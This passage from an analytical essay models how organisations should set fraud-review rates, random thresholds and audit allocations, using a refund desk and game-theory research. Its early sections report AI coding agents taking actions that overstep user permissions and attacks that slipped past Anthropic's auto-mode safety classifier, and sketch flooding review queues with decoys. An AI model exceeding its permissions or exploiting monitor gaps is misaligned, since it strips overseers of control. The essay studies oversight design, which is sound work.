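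Another option is to ask people fewer questions and have them examine each one properly, but asking fewer questions is not enough alone. In Yan's experiment, one group wrote rules in advance telling the agent to allow, ask about or never take certain kinds of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the actions that overstepped, 20 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action. Participants had chosen "ask" for most of their rules, and when asked, they approved 133 of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead.

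Whether fuller reviews are worth the time depends on how quickly a reviewer finds fraud. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the first minutes of checking remove the most errors. On that assumption, a reviewer catches more in total with many quick looks than with a few long investigations. But a reviewer can detect some frauds only by making a specific check, such as calling the courier. Suppose a full investigation takes five times as long as a quick look and catches 80% of false claims. The full investigation is then the better use of a reviewer's time only if the quick look catches fewer than 16%.

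A quick review may well catch little of what a careful adversary submits. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective with no outward sign. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. A competent fraudster will submit something closer to a silent defect.

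### Adding an automated check

Anthropic's figures strongly support adding a classifier to human review, but the gain depends on whether the reviewer can overrule it. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and the testers blocked six that it allowed. If either could block a command, together they would have blocked 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. If the testers had made the final decision on the commands the classifier flagged, and had decided as they did in the study, they would have blocked only 137.

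People sometimes overrule correct alarms, even though knowing that an alarm has gone off presumably makes them look harder. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a trial in which AI read each mammogram first and a radiologist read it second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the AI had flagged and the radiologist dismissed.

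Automated second stages also release some cases that the first stage was right to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that blocks anything doubtful, followed by a slower check that can release what the filter blocked. The second check cut the share of harmless commands blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real cases of overstepping that got through from 6.6% to 17%, although there were only 52 such cases. Organisations accept this trade because false alarms are disruptive, but they should use the catch rate of all stages combined when they calculate deterrence.

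A classifier doesn't get tired, but anyone who finds a gap in it can use that gap again. When the safety company Apollo Research built attacks to get past auto mode, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Human reviewers drawn at random are still useful for finding what such a classifier misses, even if each of them catches less than it does.

### Queues and flooding

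More reviews mean longer waits, and waits grow much faster than the number of reviews. Bartolucci and Vivo treat a reviewing team as a single queue and use a standard formula for the average wait:

wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × average review time

Here u is the share of time the team is busy, and v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). Suppose the refund desk can complete 500 reviews a day and v is 1. A claim's average wait is then four times the length of an average review at 400 reviews a day, nine times at 450, and 49 times at 490. If claims arrive at random and average 500 a day, the queue grows without limit. So a 5% chance of escalating each claim is too high, and something like 4.5% would be more realistic.

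Congestion also changes how people review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer examines a case only if its probability of error exceeds

congestion cost / (review effectiveness × loss from a missed error)

The congestion cost is the harm that an extra minute of checking does to everyone waiting behind. This harm grows as the queue lengthens, so the reviewer lets riskier cases through unexamined and spends less time on the others. In the paper's numerical example, a riskier mix of cases lengthens the queue and raises the cut-off for examining a case from about an 11% chance of being wrong to 33%. The reviewer is responding sensibly to the queue, but a case with a 25% chance of being wrong now gets no scrutiny.

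Bartolucci and Vivo do not model an adversary who deliberately creates congestion, but judging by their formulas, the tactic could work. Suppose the desk draws its 500 reviews from 1,000 claims that score above a certain mark, a review rate of 50%. Someone who submits 3,000 genuine but suspicious-looking claims reduces that rate to 12.5%, the point at which false claims start to pay. Fewer decoys might be enough, because they also make fraud rarer among the claims reviewed and put reviewers under pressure to work faster.

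Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on what a decoy costs and on what the desk does with claims it can't review in time. If it pays them automatically, the adversary profits. If it holds them until someone reviews them, the false claims earn nothing, but honest customers wait longer for their money. A deposit or a limit on claims per account would make a flood more expensive. The desk could also set aside a share of its reviews for each group of accounts, so that a flood from one group would not reduce the checks on the rest.

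## When does a random threshold beat the best fixed one?

So far, every false claim at the refund desk has been worth $100. In practice, fraudsters can often choose how much to claim, and larger false claims tend to look more suspicious. The desk can make large false claims too risky by varying its threshold at random, without the expense of a strict threshold every day.

Suppose a fraud ring sends the desk one batch of false claims a day. A large batch earns the ring $1,000 and a small one $400, and the desk loses whatever the ring gains. If the desk catches a batch, the ring earns nothing from it and loses accounts worth $200. The desk can set a strict threshold, which costs it $600 a day in false alarms, or a lenient one, which costs $200. The strict threshold catches large batches but not small ones, and the lenient threshold catches neither.

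| | Large batch | Small batch |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | desk −6, ring −2 | desk −10, ring +4 |
| Lenient threshold | desk −12, ring +10 | desk −6, ring +4 |

If the strict threshold is permanent, the ring sends small batches and the desk loses 6 + 4 = 10 a day. If the lenient threshold is permanent, the ring sends large batches and the desk loses 2 + 10 = 12 a day. The strict threshold is therefore the best fixed one.

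Now suppose the desk draws its threshold each morning, choosing the strict one with probability x, and the ring must send its batch without knowing the result. On average, a large batch is worth

(1 − x) × 10 − x × 2 = 10 − 12x

A small batch is always worth 4 to the ring, so small and large batches are equally attractive when x is 1/2. At that rate, the desk loses an average of 4 a day to false alarms. If the ring sends small batches, the desk loses another 4, for a total of 8, which is 20% less than with the best fixed threshold. But the ring could equally well send large batches, and the desk would then lose 9. Choosing the strict threshold 51% of the time makes small batches the better choice for the ring, and the desk then loses only 8.04.

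The desk saves money because the possibility of a strict threshold keeps the ring's batch small even on lenient days, when the desk has fewer false alarms.

Randomizing stops helping if the small batch is also worth 10. The ring then sends small batches every day, and no threshold catches them. The strict threshold costs 16, the lenient one costs 12, and any mixture of the two costs something in between. The table gives the results for other values.

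| Value of small batch | Best fixed threshold costs | Strict days in best mixture | Best mixture costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (strict) | 83% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 10 (strict) | 50% | 8 |
| 6 | 12 (either) | 33% | 9.3 |
| 8 | 12 (lenient) | 17% | 10.7 |
| 10 | 12 (lenient) | 0% | 12 |

The top row is the deterrence problem from earlier, since a small batch worth nothing is no better than staying honest. The strict threshold must apply 10/12 of the time, which is g / (g + L) with a gain g of 10 and a loss L of 2.

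In the other rows, the random threshold diverts the ring to smaller frauds instead of deterring it. This can work even if the ring loses nothing by getting caught. If it used throwaway accounts, for example, the desk would need the strict threshold on 60% of days and would lose 8.4 a day, which is still less than 10.

### Random operating points

*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) studies this problem with a range of thresholds. Each threshold gives a detector a false-alarm rate and a rate of catching attacks. This pair is called an operating point, and a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all of a detector's operating points.

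The running example is an attacker who tries to break into a server by guessing passwords. The attacker chooses how many guesses to make per second, and the defender chooses the guess rate that triggers an investigation. An attack above this threshold fails, and the attacker incurs a penalty. Any other attack succeeds, and its reward grows with the guess rate. The attacker can also choose not to attack and get nothing.

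The defender also faces background attackers, who never adapt. They and the false alarms together cost

false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + share of background attacks missed × cost of a miss

An adaptive attacker who gets through adds a further loss, which depends on the attack's intensity and the ratio of adaptive to background attackers.

Lisý and colleagues solve this game in two ways. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker responds to them. In a Nash equilibrium, both sides choose without seeing the other's strategy. The refund desk's loss of 8 a day is the Stackelberg result. Without commitment, the ring could not send small batches every day, because the desk would notice and switch permanently to the lenient threshold. In the Nash equilibrium, the ring sends a large batch on 40% of days, which makes the desk's expected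 loss 8.4 a day under either threshold. Commitment therefore saves the desk 0.4 a day here, while randomising saves it at least 1.6 a day with or without commitment.

With a continuous range of attacks, the best strategy can require infinitely many thresholds. In one of the paper's examples, attack intensity t runs from 0 to 1, and the attacker gains 1 + t if undetected and loses 1 if caught. By the same condition as before, deterring an attack of intensity t takes a detection probability of (1 + t) / (2 + t), which rises smoothly from 1/2 at t = 0 to 3/5 at t = 1/2. A finite set of thresholds can only raise the detection probability in steps, so the defender catches some attacks more often than deterrence requires. This causes extra false alarms, and adding another threshold always reduces them slightly.

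Lisý and colleagues found that mixing just two thresholds can cut the defender's costs substantially. The saving from adding more soon becomes negligible. They also prove that if the costs change by at most ε between neighbouring thresholds, using only those thresholds raises the defender's costs by at most 2ε.

They then calculated the best strategies for ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system. Across 34 curves, a committed random strategy cost 15% less on average than the best fixed threshold, with savings ranging from 5% to 20%. Without commitment, the average saving was 9%. For the two detectors they examined in detail, a fixed threshold chosen with adaptive attackers in mind did little better than one chosen without considering them, so nearly all the benefit came from randomising.

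However, no real attackers took part. The researchers chose the costs themselves and assumed that attackers always find the best response. Some of the strategies would also overwhelm a human team. In one, the defender spent 13.5% of the time at a threshold that flagged nearly 80% of harmless events. At the refund desk, that threshold alone would use about twice the review budget.

Engineers already randomise between thresholds to compensate for a dent in an ROC curve. Mixing a threshold from each side of the dent gives the same false-alarm rate as the threshold in the middle and catches more attacks. Lisý and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when attackers adapt. An attacker facing the middle threshold stops just below it, while one facing the mixture stops just below the stricter or the more lenient of the two. Because the attacks change with the thresholds, the dented curve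 no longer predicts the defender's losses.

### Why a fixed classifier can sometimes match any random one

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict these results. It proves that for any random classifier with two classes, some fixed classifier has an adversarial risk at least as low. Adversarial risk is the probability of an error when an adversary can alter each case in the most damaging way within a set limit. The adversary knows the possible classifiers and the odds of each, but not which one the defender will draw.

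A random mixture can still beat every classifier in it. Suppose the refund desk has one detector that checks purchase history and another that checks delivery records, and a fraudster can fake either record but not both. If the desk always uses the same detector, the fraudster can fake the record it checks and get through every time. If the desk picks a detector at random for each claim, with equal odds, faking either record works only half the time.

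Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call this advantage the matching-penny gap, after the game in which one player tries to match the other's coin. For a given case, it is the difference between two probabilities:

1. the probability of drawing a classifier that at least one disguise could fool;
2. the highest probability, for any single disguise, of drawing a classifier that it fools.

In the example, the first is 1 and the second is 1/2, so the gap is 1/2. They prove that the adversarial risk of a mixture equals the average risk of its classifiers minus the average gap. The mixture's risk here is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. In their most extreme example, an adversary can fool each of infinitely many classifiers every time, yet a mixture of them makes no errors.

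Thresholds on a single score have no such gap. Any claim that scores below a strict threshold also scores below a more lenient one, so the disguise with the lowest score gets past every threshold that any disguise could. The risk of a random threshold is therefore the average of the risks of the fixed thresholds it mixes, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them.

The general theorem follows from this. A random classifier flags each case with some probability. The desk can reproduce it by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and flagging every case whose probability of being flagged is higher than that number. This is a random threshold on a single scale, so the best fixed threshold on that scale does at least as well.

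When one of the two detectors is chosen at random, a claim that only one of them would flag has a 1/2 probability of being flagged. A fixed threshold below 1/2 on that probability therefore flags every claim that either detector would flag, which catches everyone who can fake only one record. If the desk has the capacity to run both detectors and review everything they flag, it does not need to choose between them at random.

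Mixing two thresholds on one score saved the refund desk money because the fraud ring had to give up 6 to be safe from the strict threshold, by sending a small batch worth 4 instead of a large one worth 10. The theorem leaves out this loss because adversarial risk counts every missed attack as one error, however much the attacker gained. An attacker who can get under the strict threshold therefore gives up nothing by doing so, just as the ring would give up nothing if both batches were worth 10. The theorem's adversary also has no reason to stop attacking, because there is no penalty for getting caught.

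False-alarm costs also matter, because without them the desk would use the strict threshold every day. But they aren't enough to make mixing worthwhile. When both batches are worth 10, the strict threshold still costs 4 more than the lenient one, and mixing does not help. Adversarial risk already counts false alarms as errors, and the theorem would still hold if they were given more weight, because its reasoning applies to each class separately.

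A limited review budget can justify randomness even when every attack is worth the same. Suppose 1,000 of the day's claims score 80 or more, and fraudsters can lower their scores to 80 but no further. The desk can review only 500 claims, so a fixed threshold has to be above 80. The fraudsters then keep their scores just below it, and reviewers see none of their claims. If the desk instead reviews a random half of the claims scoring 80 or more, reviewers see half of the false ones. A fixed threshold at 80 would find them all, as the theorem implies, but would need 1,000 reviews. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2015) uses one model to learn what attackers want and a separate, randomised rule to decide what to do within operational limits like this.

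Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that their theorem fails with more than two classes. Suppose three types of fraud are equally common, each has its own review team, and a fraudster can make a claim look equally like their own type and one of the other two. A fixed rule has to send all claims that look like the same two types to one team, so it can always be right about only one type and may be wrong about two-thirds of claims. Tossing a coin between the two plausible teams reduces this to half. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) analyses another case, in which three classes can all look the same and the robust classifier gives each a probability of 1/3. Escalation is a choice between two options, though, so this exception matters mainly for deciding who should review a case.

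### Mixing different detectors

How much a desk gains by switching between detectors depends on how often they disagree. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, consider an attacker who designs an input to fool one of two classifiers. The attack always works if the defender uses that classifier, but works against the other only with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the two disagree.

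If the defender uses the first classifier with probability p, an attack on it succeeds with probability 1 − Δ + pΔ, and an attack on the second succeeds with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker chooses the attack more likely to succeed, so the defender does best with p = 1/2, even if one classifier is more accurate than the other. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

The improvement is small if both classifiers are accurate. Two classifiers that are each wrong 5% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, so the attack would succeed at least 95% of the time. Taken literally, the formula implies that inaccurate classifiers are better because they disagree more. Vorobeychik and Li reject that as practical advice and treat it as a limitation of considering only targeted attacks.

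They reach nearly the opposite conclusion about indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs at once and aren't designed around a particular one. Against these attacks, the defender should usually use only the more accurate classifier. Mass-produced refund fraud probably falls between targeted and indiscriminate attacks, since fraudsters adapt to the desk's rules but don't craft each claim individually.

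Geary and Gouk show that randomising strictly improves accuracy when people game a classifier, provided that the best fixed classifier still makes some errors and there are two equally good classifiers with no best response in common. Their proof mixes the two equally, so that nobody can respond perfectly to both. They expect this to happen when the data contain redundant information and each classifier relies on a different part of it, since gaming both then takes more effort than gaming one. This is a reason for the refund desk to build detectors on separate kinds of evidence, because two models trained on the same purchase records would probably miss most of the same cases.

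### Setting the odds by what an attack is worth

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, let the defender use any classifier or any random mixture of classifiers. Attackers choose the form of their attack, and each form has its own gain if it passes and loss if caught. The defender's loss from a false alarm can also vary from case to case. The game has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies.

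The best defence for a single type of attacker depends on one number, G, which is the average gain that the defender is prepared to allow. The defender should detect each possible attack with probability

(gain if it passes − G) / (gain if it passes + loss if caught)

or zero if that is negative. This is the lowest detection probability that keeps the attacker's average gain down to G, so it also minimises false alarms. In the fraud ring example, G is 4. The large batch needs a detection probability of (10 − 4) / (10 + 2) = 1/2 and the small one needs zero, which matches the earlier answer. Setting G to zero gives the deterrence condition again.

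A higher G means fewer false alarms but larger losses to attackers, and the defender chooses the value with the lowest total cost. With several types of attacker, each type has its own G, and the defender applies the highest detection probability that any type requires. The defender then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and flags every case whose required detection probability is at least that high. This number is a random threshold on a scale based on what each attack would gain and lose. A score based only on the likelihood of fraud would rank the cases differently.

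Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with 284,807 card transactions from September 2013. In their version of the game, a fraudster gains the amount of the transaction if it passes and loses nothing if it fails. Blocking a genuine transaction costs the bank a fraction of its value. The best strategy flags a €700 transaction about 90% of the time when that fraction is 0.6%, and about 10% of the time when it is 7.4%. By the formula, a fraudster gains an average of roughly €70 per attempt in the first case and €630 in the second.

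The bank can calculate this strategy without knowing the distribution of genuine transactions. It can estimate the best G from a labelled sample if it knows the gains and costs for the cases in the sample. For many organisations, the attacker's gains will be the hardest to estimate. A refund has an obvious cash value, but the value of a stolen password or a piece of malicious code depends on what the attacker does with it.

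### When disguise takes effort

Disguising an attack can take money or effort even when every successful attack is worth the same. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* gives an example. Half of the applicants are qualified and have a score of 2, and the other half are unqualified and have a score of 1. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the rule accepts only people with a score of 2, all the unqualified applicants raise their scores and the rule accepts everyone. Accepting everybody or nobody is no better, so every fixed threshold is right only half the time.

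Now suppose the rule always accepts a score of 2 and accepts a score of 1 half the time. Moving up raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which only equals the cost of moving, so nobody moves. The rule then classifies every qualified applicant and half of the unqualified ones correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. It is equivalent to choosing randomly between two thresholds on a single score, so it has no matching-penny gap. It works because disguise has a cost for applicants, whereas under adversarial risk, disguise within the limit has no cost.

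The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions about costs, a rule of this kind maximizes efficiency, defined as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste on raising their scores. Under such a rule, the probability of acceptance rises with the score, but too slowly to make raising a score worthwhile. At the refund desk, each percentage point added to the review rate costs someone with a false claim $8 on average. The review rate could therefore fall by one percentage point for every $8 of effort needed to lower a score, without giving anyone a reason to disguise a claim.

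A system that is still learning its rule may do better by drawing a classifier at random and showing it to applicants before they respond. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) studies a learner that classifies applicants one after another and sees only their altered features. It compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best fixed rule in hindsight. If applicants respond before the draw, the learner's excess mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of applicants. If they see the chosen classifier first, the excess per applicant can shrink towards zero. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that openness helps the learner and the applicants cooperate against the adversary who decides which applicants arrive. For example, a qualified applicant who knows the rule can make sure to meet it.

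This advice would backfire against the fraud ring. If the desk announced each morning's threshold, the ring would send small batches on strict days and large ones on lenient days. The desk would lose an average of 11 a day, more than with the strict threshold alone. The results differ because Ahmadi and colleagues count every mistake equally, while the desk benefits by making the ring settle for a less valuable fraud.

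Randomness also seems to help a learner mainly at the start. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, analyse the case where applicants see the chosen classifier and one of the candidate rules is perfect. Their algorithm occasionally accepts everyone, which removes any reason for disguise and lets it learn from people's true features. Over short periods, it makes fewer mistakes than the best guarantee known for a fixed method. But once the number of applicants exceeds

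complexity of the candidate rules × (number of disguises available to each person)²

no random method can beat the lower limit already known for fixed ones. With a complexity of 5 and 20 possible disguises, this is 2,000 applicants, ignoring constant factors. The refund desk handles that many before lunch.

### Random audits

Economists studied a similar problem in taxes and insurance, where one side knows its own income or losses and the other can verify them only at a cost. Robert Townsend published an early model of costly verification in 1979, and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png examined optimal auditing in insurance and redistribution ten years later. Checking every suspicious report provides more deterrence than is needed, which is the argument for both random audits and the refund desk's 12.5% review rate.

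Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, work out which combinations of payments and audits are efficient when an authority collects money from someone whose wealth it can't see. The authority sets the payment before an audit, the payment after one, and the probability of an audit for each level of reported wealth. In the efficient schemes, audits are random and become less likely as reported wealth rises, because a higher report leaves less to gain by lying. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, show that a smaller set of schemes is enough to achieve anything the authority could achieve with the full set.

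A large refund claim is like a report of low wealth because both reduce what the other side keeps. With the same penalty and catch rate as before, deterrence requires reviewing 6.6% of $50 claims, 12.5% of $100 claims and 22.7% of $200 claims. A 12.5% rate for all three would leave the $200 claims profitable and review the $50 claims more often than necessary.

Border and Sobel's efficient schemes also give people a rebate after an audit. Suppose the refund desk charged about $11 to file a $100 claim and paid a $100 bonus to every claimant whose claim passed a review as honest. Honest claimants would break even on average, but false claims would be less attractive. The necessary review rate would therefore fall from 12.5% to 11.4%, even though the desk would also pay the bonus on false claims that reviewers missed. Paying a bonus led to more fraud in the inspection game, but there the desk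 had not committed to a review rate. Few retailers would want to try this scheme, because nearly nine in ten honest customers would lose $11 and the desk would save only about 114 reviews a day, worth about $570.

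## How should a limited number of reviews be spread over high-risk and low-risk cases?

If the refund desk has enough reviewers, it can review claims of each size often enough to make every false claim unprofitable. Otherwise, it has to choose which false claims to leave profitable. The best choice depends mainly on whether fraudsters can switch from one kind of claim to another.

### Security games

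Game theorists model the case where attackers can switch targets as a security game. A defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to a probability of guarding each one. The attacker learns these probabilities and picks the target with the highest expected gain. Versions of this model have guided real patrols. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies it to auditing. In the paper's main example, hospital employees may look at patients' records without a good reason. Each access to a record is a possible target, and the hospital can audit only some of them.

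At the refund desk, the targets are types of claim. Suppose that half of the day's 10,000 claims are for $300 and half are for $100, and that the desk now has the staff to review 2,000, or 20%. As before, a caught claimant loses $900 and reviewers recognise 80% of the false claims they see. At a review rate of p, a false $300 claim is worth an average of

300 − 0.8 × p × (300 + 900) = 300 − 960p

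and a false $100 claim is worth 100 − 800p. The table compares four ways to use the 2,000 reviews.

| Review rate for $300 claims | Review rate for $100 claims | Value of a false $300 claim | Value of a false $100 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | $108 | −$60 |
| 40% | 0% | −$84 | $100 |
| 30% | 10% | $12 | $20 |
| 29.5% | 10.5% | $16.40 | $16.40 |

A fraudster who knows the rates takes the better of the two values in each row. Moving a review from one type to the other makes the first more attractive and the second less so. The fraudster's best option is therefore worth least when the two values are equal. The two rates must add up to 40%, because the types are equally common and the average is 20%, so

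300 − 960p = 100 − 800 × (0.4 − p)

which gives p = 29.5% for the $300 claims and leaves 10.5% for the others. Uniform review wastes effort on $100 claims, which a rate of 12.5% would already deter, and leaves a $300 fraud worth $108.

The desk is close to deterring both types. It would need rates of 31.3% and 12.5%, or 2,188 reviews a day. With fewer, it has to accept some average gain, G, and review each type at the rate

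(gain − G) / (catch rate × (gain + loss if caught))

This is Roussillon and Loiseau's formula for detection probabilities, divided by the catch rate. In their game the cost of false alarms determined G, while here the review budget does.

The formula doesn't include the share of each type that has been false in the past. A detector trained on old cases might rate $100 claims as very safe because fraudsters used to prefer $300 ones. If the desk then stopped reviewing $100 claims, fraudsters would have a reason to switch to them. Past frequency is a good guide only when people don't adapt their claims to the review rates.

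When both claims are worth $16.40 to the fraudster, the desk still loses more if the fraudster picks the larger one. A false $300 claim costs the desk an average of $229, after allowing for the chance of catching it, and a false $100 claim costs it $92. Moving three reviews a day from the $100 claims to the $300 ones makes the smaller fraud slightly more attractive than the larger one. For each target, Blocki and colleagues find the probabilities that are best for the defender among those that would lead the attacker to choose that target. They then compare the defender's results across all the targets.

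Some targets may get no reviews at all. Blocki and colleagues prove that, under the best allocation, every target that is ever audited is exactly as attractive as the one the attacker chooses. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a "water-filling" method that finds such an allocation. The desk would start with the type of claim most profitable to the attacker and add reviews until its value fell to that of the next type, then add reviews to both together. A false $300 claim is worth more to the attacker than an unreviewed false $100 claim until the desk reviews 20.8% of the $300 claims, which takes 1,042 reviews a day. With only 500 reviews, the desk should therefore use them all on $300 claims, though a false $300 claim would still be worth $204 to the attacker.

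If every successful claim pays the same amount and carries the same penalty, the method gives every claim the same review rate. Uniform sampling is then the best plan, provided fraudsters can make their claims look like any of the others.

### Audit games and crowding

Blocki and colleagues also let the defender choose the punishment. A heavier punishment makes every audit deter more, but in their model the defender pays for it whether or not anyone gets caught. A hospital with very high fines may end up with frightened and less productive staff. At the refund desk, raising the loss for a caught claimant from $900 to about $1,010 would let 2,000 reviews deter both types of fraud. The alternative is to pay $940 a day for 188 more reviews. The heavier penalty is better only if it costs the retailer less than that, for instance in honest customers who leave because they fear being penalized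 by mistake.

Finding the best punishment is harder than finding the best audit rates. Once the punishment is fixed, a computer can solve for the rates with linear programming, a standard method. But the defender's result can rise and fall several times as the punishment increases, so a simple search may settle on the wrong punishment. Blocki and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets as close to the best answer as the user wants. Their later paper, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), extends the model to auditors who can each check only some of the targets, and to punishments that differ between targets. A refund desk would need the first extension if only two of its reviewers could read courier records.

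A fixed number of reviews doesn't guarantee a fixed review rate, because fraud changes how many claims of each type there are. Das and colleagues study a large group of people who can exaggerate what they are entitled to, and assume the group settles on the stable outcome that is worst for the auditor. Their motivating example is an American benefit that pays only people with less than $2,000 in countable assets.

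Suppose half of the refund desk's customers are owed $100 and half are owed $300, and that those owed $100 can ask for $300 instead. If nobody exaggerates, the desk can use its 2,000 reviews on 40% of the $300 claims, and exaggerating would lose money on average. If everybody exaggerates, there are 10,000 claims for $300 and the review rate falls to 20%. An exaggerated claim is then worth $108 on average, compared with $100 for an honest one, so people keep exaggerating. Both outcomes are stable, and the desk can't be sure which it will get.

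Das and colleagues calculate the budget at which the bad outcome disappears. For this desk, the review rate must exceed

(300 − 100) / (0.8 × 1,200) = 20.8%

even if every customer claims $300, which takes 2,084 reviews a day. The desk can then promise to move all its reviews to the $300 claims whenever there are more of them than usual. Exaggerating would not pay even if everyone did it, so the surge never starts. Below that budget, no allocation rules out the bad outcome. Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a false report and leave unreliable audits to future work, so the 80% catch rate in this calculation is an addition to their model.

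They also prove that heavier penalties never hurt an auditor who commits to audit rates in advance. If the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve the rates and leave everyone's incentives unchanged. The desk made the same saving in the inspection game, but without commitment the saving did not reduce fraud.

Reviews also have to be spread over time. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) studied a cybersecurity centre with a limited reserve of analyst hours for each two-week period. A program decided when to use the reserve to stop a backlog of alerts from building up. The researchers trained simulated attackers to overwhelm it. The program resisted most of them, but one attacker exploited a rigid assumption in how it allotted analysts and used up the reserve with relatively few alerts. After retraining against this attack, the program let the backlog grow longer before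 using the reserve, and the researchers found no further attack that worked.

### When to concentrate reviews

Setting review rates so that both types of fraud are worth the same can be a poor plan when people can't switch between them. At review rates of 29.5% and 10.5%, a false claim of either type is still worth $16.40. If the size of a claim depends on what the customer bought, customers can't choose between the types, and the desk's 2,000 reviews won't deter anyone who follows the formula exactly.

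It would do better to review 31.3% of the $300 claims, which takes 1,563 reviews and deters fraud in those claims. The remaining 437 reviews are too few to deter fraud in all 5,000 of the $100 claims, but they are enough for a 12.5% review rate in 70% of them.

The same reasoning applies to the original desk, whose uniform 5% review rate deters nobody. If the desk instead reviews cases at the necessary 12.5% rate in 40% of its categories and reviews nothing in the rest, it deters fraud in that 40%.

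Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, use this argument to explain why police sometimes concentrate on one group or place for no apparent reason. They imagine 100 people, half of whom would never commit a crime. The other half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random from all 100, everyone faces a 50% chance of a check, and all 50 potential offenders offend. Suppose instead that half of the people in each group have brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check only people with brown eyes, and all of them. Only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes then offend, so crime falls by half.

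The benefit of concentrating reviews depends on how people's tolerance for risk varies. The table shows the share of would-be cheats that the refund desk deters with 500 reviews a day, under three assumptions about the review rate needed to deter them.

| Review rate needed to deter them | 5% of all claims reviewed | 12.5% reviewed in 40% of categories, none elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% for everyone | 0% | 40% |
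| Spread evenly from 0% to 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 4% for half of them, 25% for the other half | 50% | 20% |

In the last case, a low review rate already deters half of the people, and concentrating the reviews loses that deterrence. The best plan is to review about 95% of categories at a rate of 4% and the remaining 5% at a rate of 25%, which deters 52% of people. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two groups, whatever the pattern of tolerance, although the groups may differ in size.

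Few organisations know which of these cases they are in. In the Leipzig experiments, theft changed gradually with the incentives instead of stopping at a threshold, so the gain from concentrating reviews is probably smaller than in the first row.

Concentration also requires that people know which group they are in and can't leave it. Product categories would be a bad choice for the refund desk, because a fraudster can buy something else. The desk could instead pick 40% of existing accounts at random and tell the holders that one in eight of their claims will be reviewed this month. Someone with several accounts could still use an unselected one. Selected customers would also face more delays than others who are no less suspicious. Choosing new accounts each month would share the burden more fairly, but a patient fraudster could then wait for a month when their account isn't selected.

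In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) applies similar reasoning to exams, using drivers and speed limits as an analogy. He concludes that incentives should be concentrated for people who find the desired behaviour difficult. For students who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the test will cover.

A concentrated policy has the advantage of making it possible to measure how much reviews deter. In the eye-colour example, nobody in the checked group offends and half of the unchecked group does. The groups are otherwise alike, so using one more check to move one person into the checked group should prevent half a crime on average. Eeckhout and colleagues used this method on announced speed checks in Belgium and estimated that the benefit of additional enforcement was close to its cost. The refund desk could likewise compare false claims in selected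 and unselected accounts, but only if it reviewed at least a few claims from the unselected ones.

### Profiles and random searches at airports

Airports have to divide their more thorough searches between passengers who look suspicious and passengers chosen at random. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for a course at MIT, compared two ways of doing this. It was a response to CAPS, an American system that gave each passenger a risk score from data such as ticket purchases. Passengers could tell from their treatment whether CAPS had flagged them.

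In their model, everyone goes through a standard check that catches 25% of armed attackers, and some passengers get a fuller search that catches 75%. The probability of catching an attacker is therefore

25% + 50% × probability of a fuller search

Both schemes search 8% of passengers. One chooses all of them uniformly at random and catches 25% + 4% = 29% of attackers. The other chooses 6% by risk score and 2% at random, and the share of attackers it catches depends on how often the profile flags them. If the profile flags half of attackers, the scheme catches 51%.

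However, a person who has travelled several times without being flagged probably has a low score. As unflagged trips accumulate, the probability that the profile will flag them on the next trip falls towards zero. That leaves only the 2% random search, and the probability of catching the attacker falls to 26%. In computer simulations, the profile did worse than uniform selection after about four unflagged trips and added nothing after about six. Making the profile more accurate barely changed these numbers.

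Chakrabarti and Strauss had no real data for any of this. They set the 25% and 75% catch rates arbitrarily. The real scores were secret, so they assumed the scores followed bell curves and tried several averages.

The 3-point advantage of uniform selection is small compared with what the profile gains against people who haven't tested it. If the profile flags half of untested attackers, it does better on average unless at least 88% of attackers have learned that their scores are low. The average is a reasonable guide for a refund desk, which faces many separate fraudsters, but it is less useful against a terrorist group that needs only one member to get through, because the group can choose the member with the best chance.

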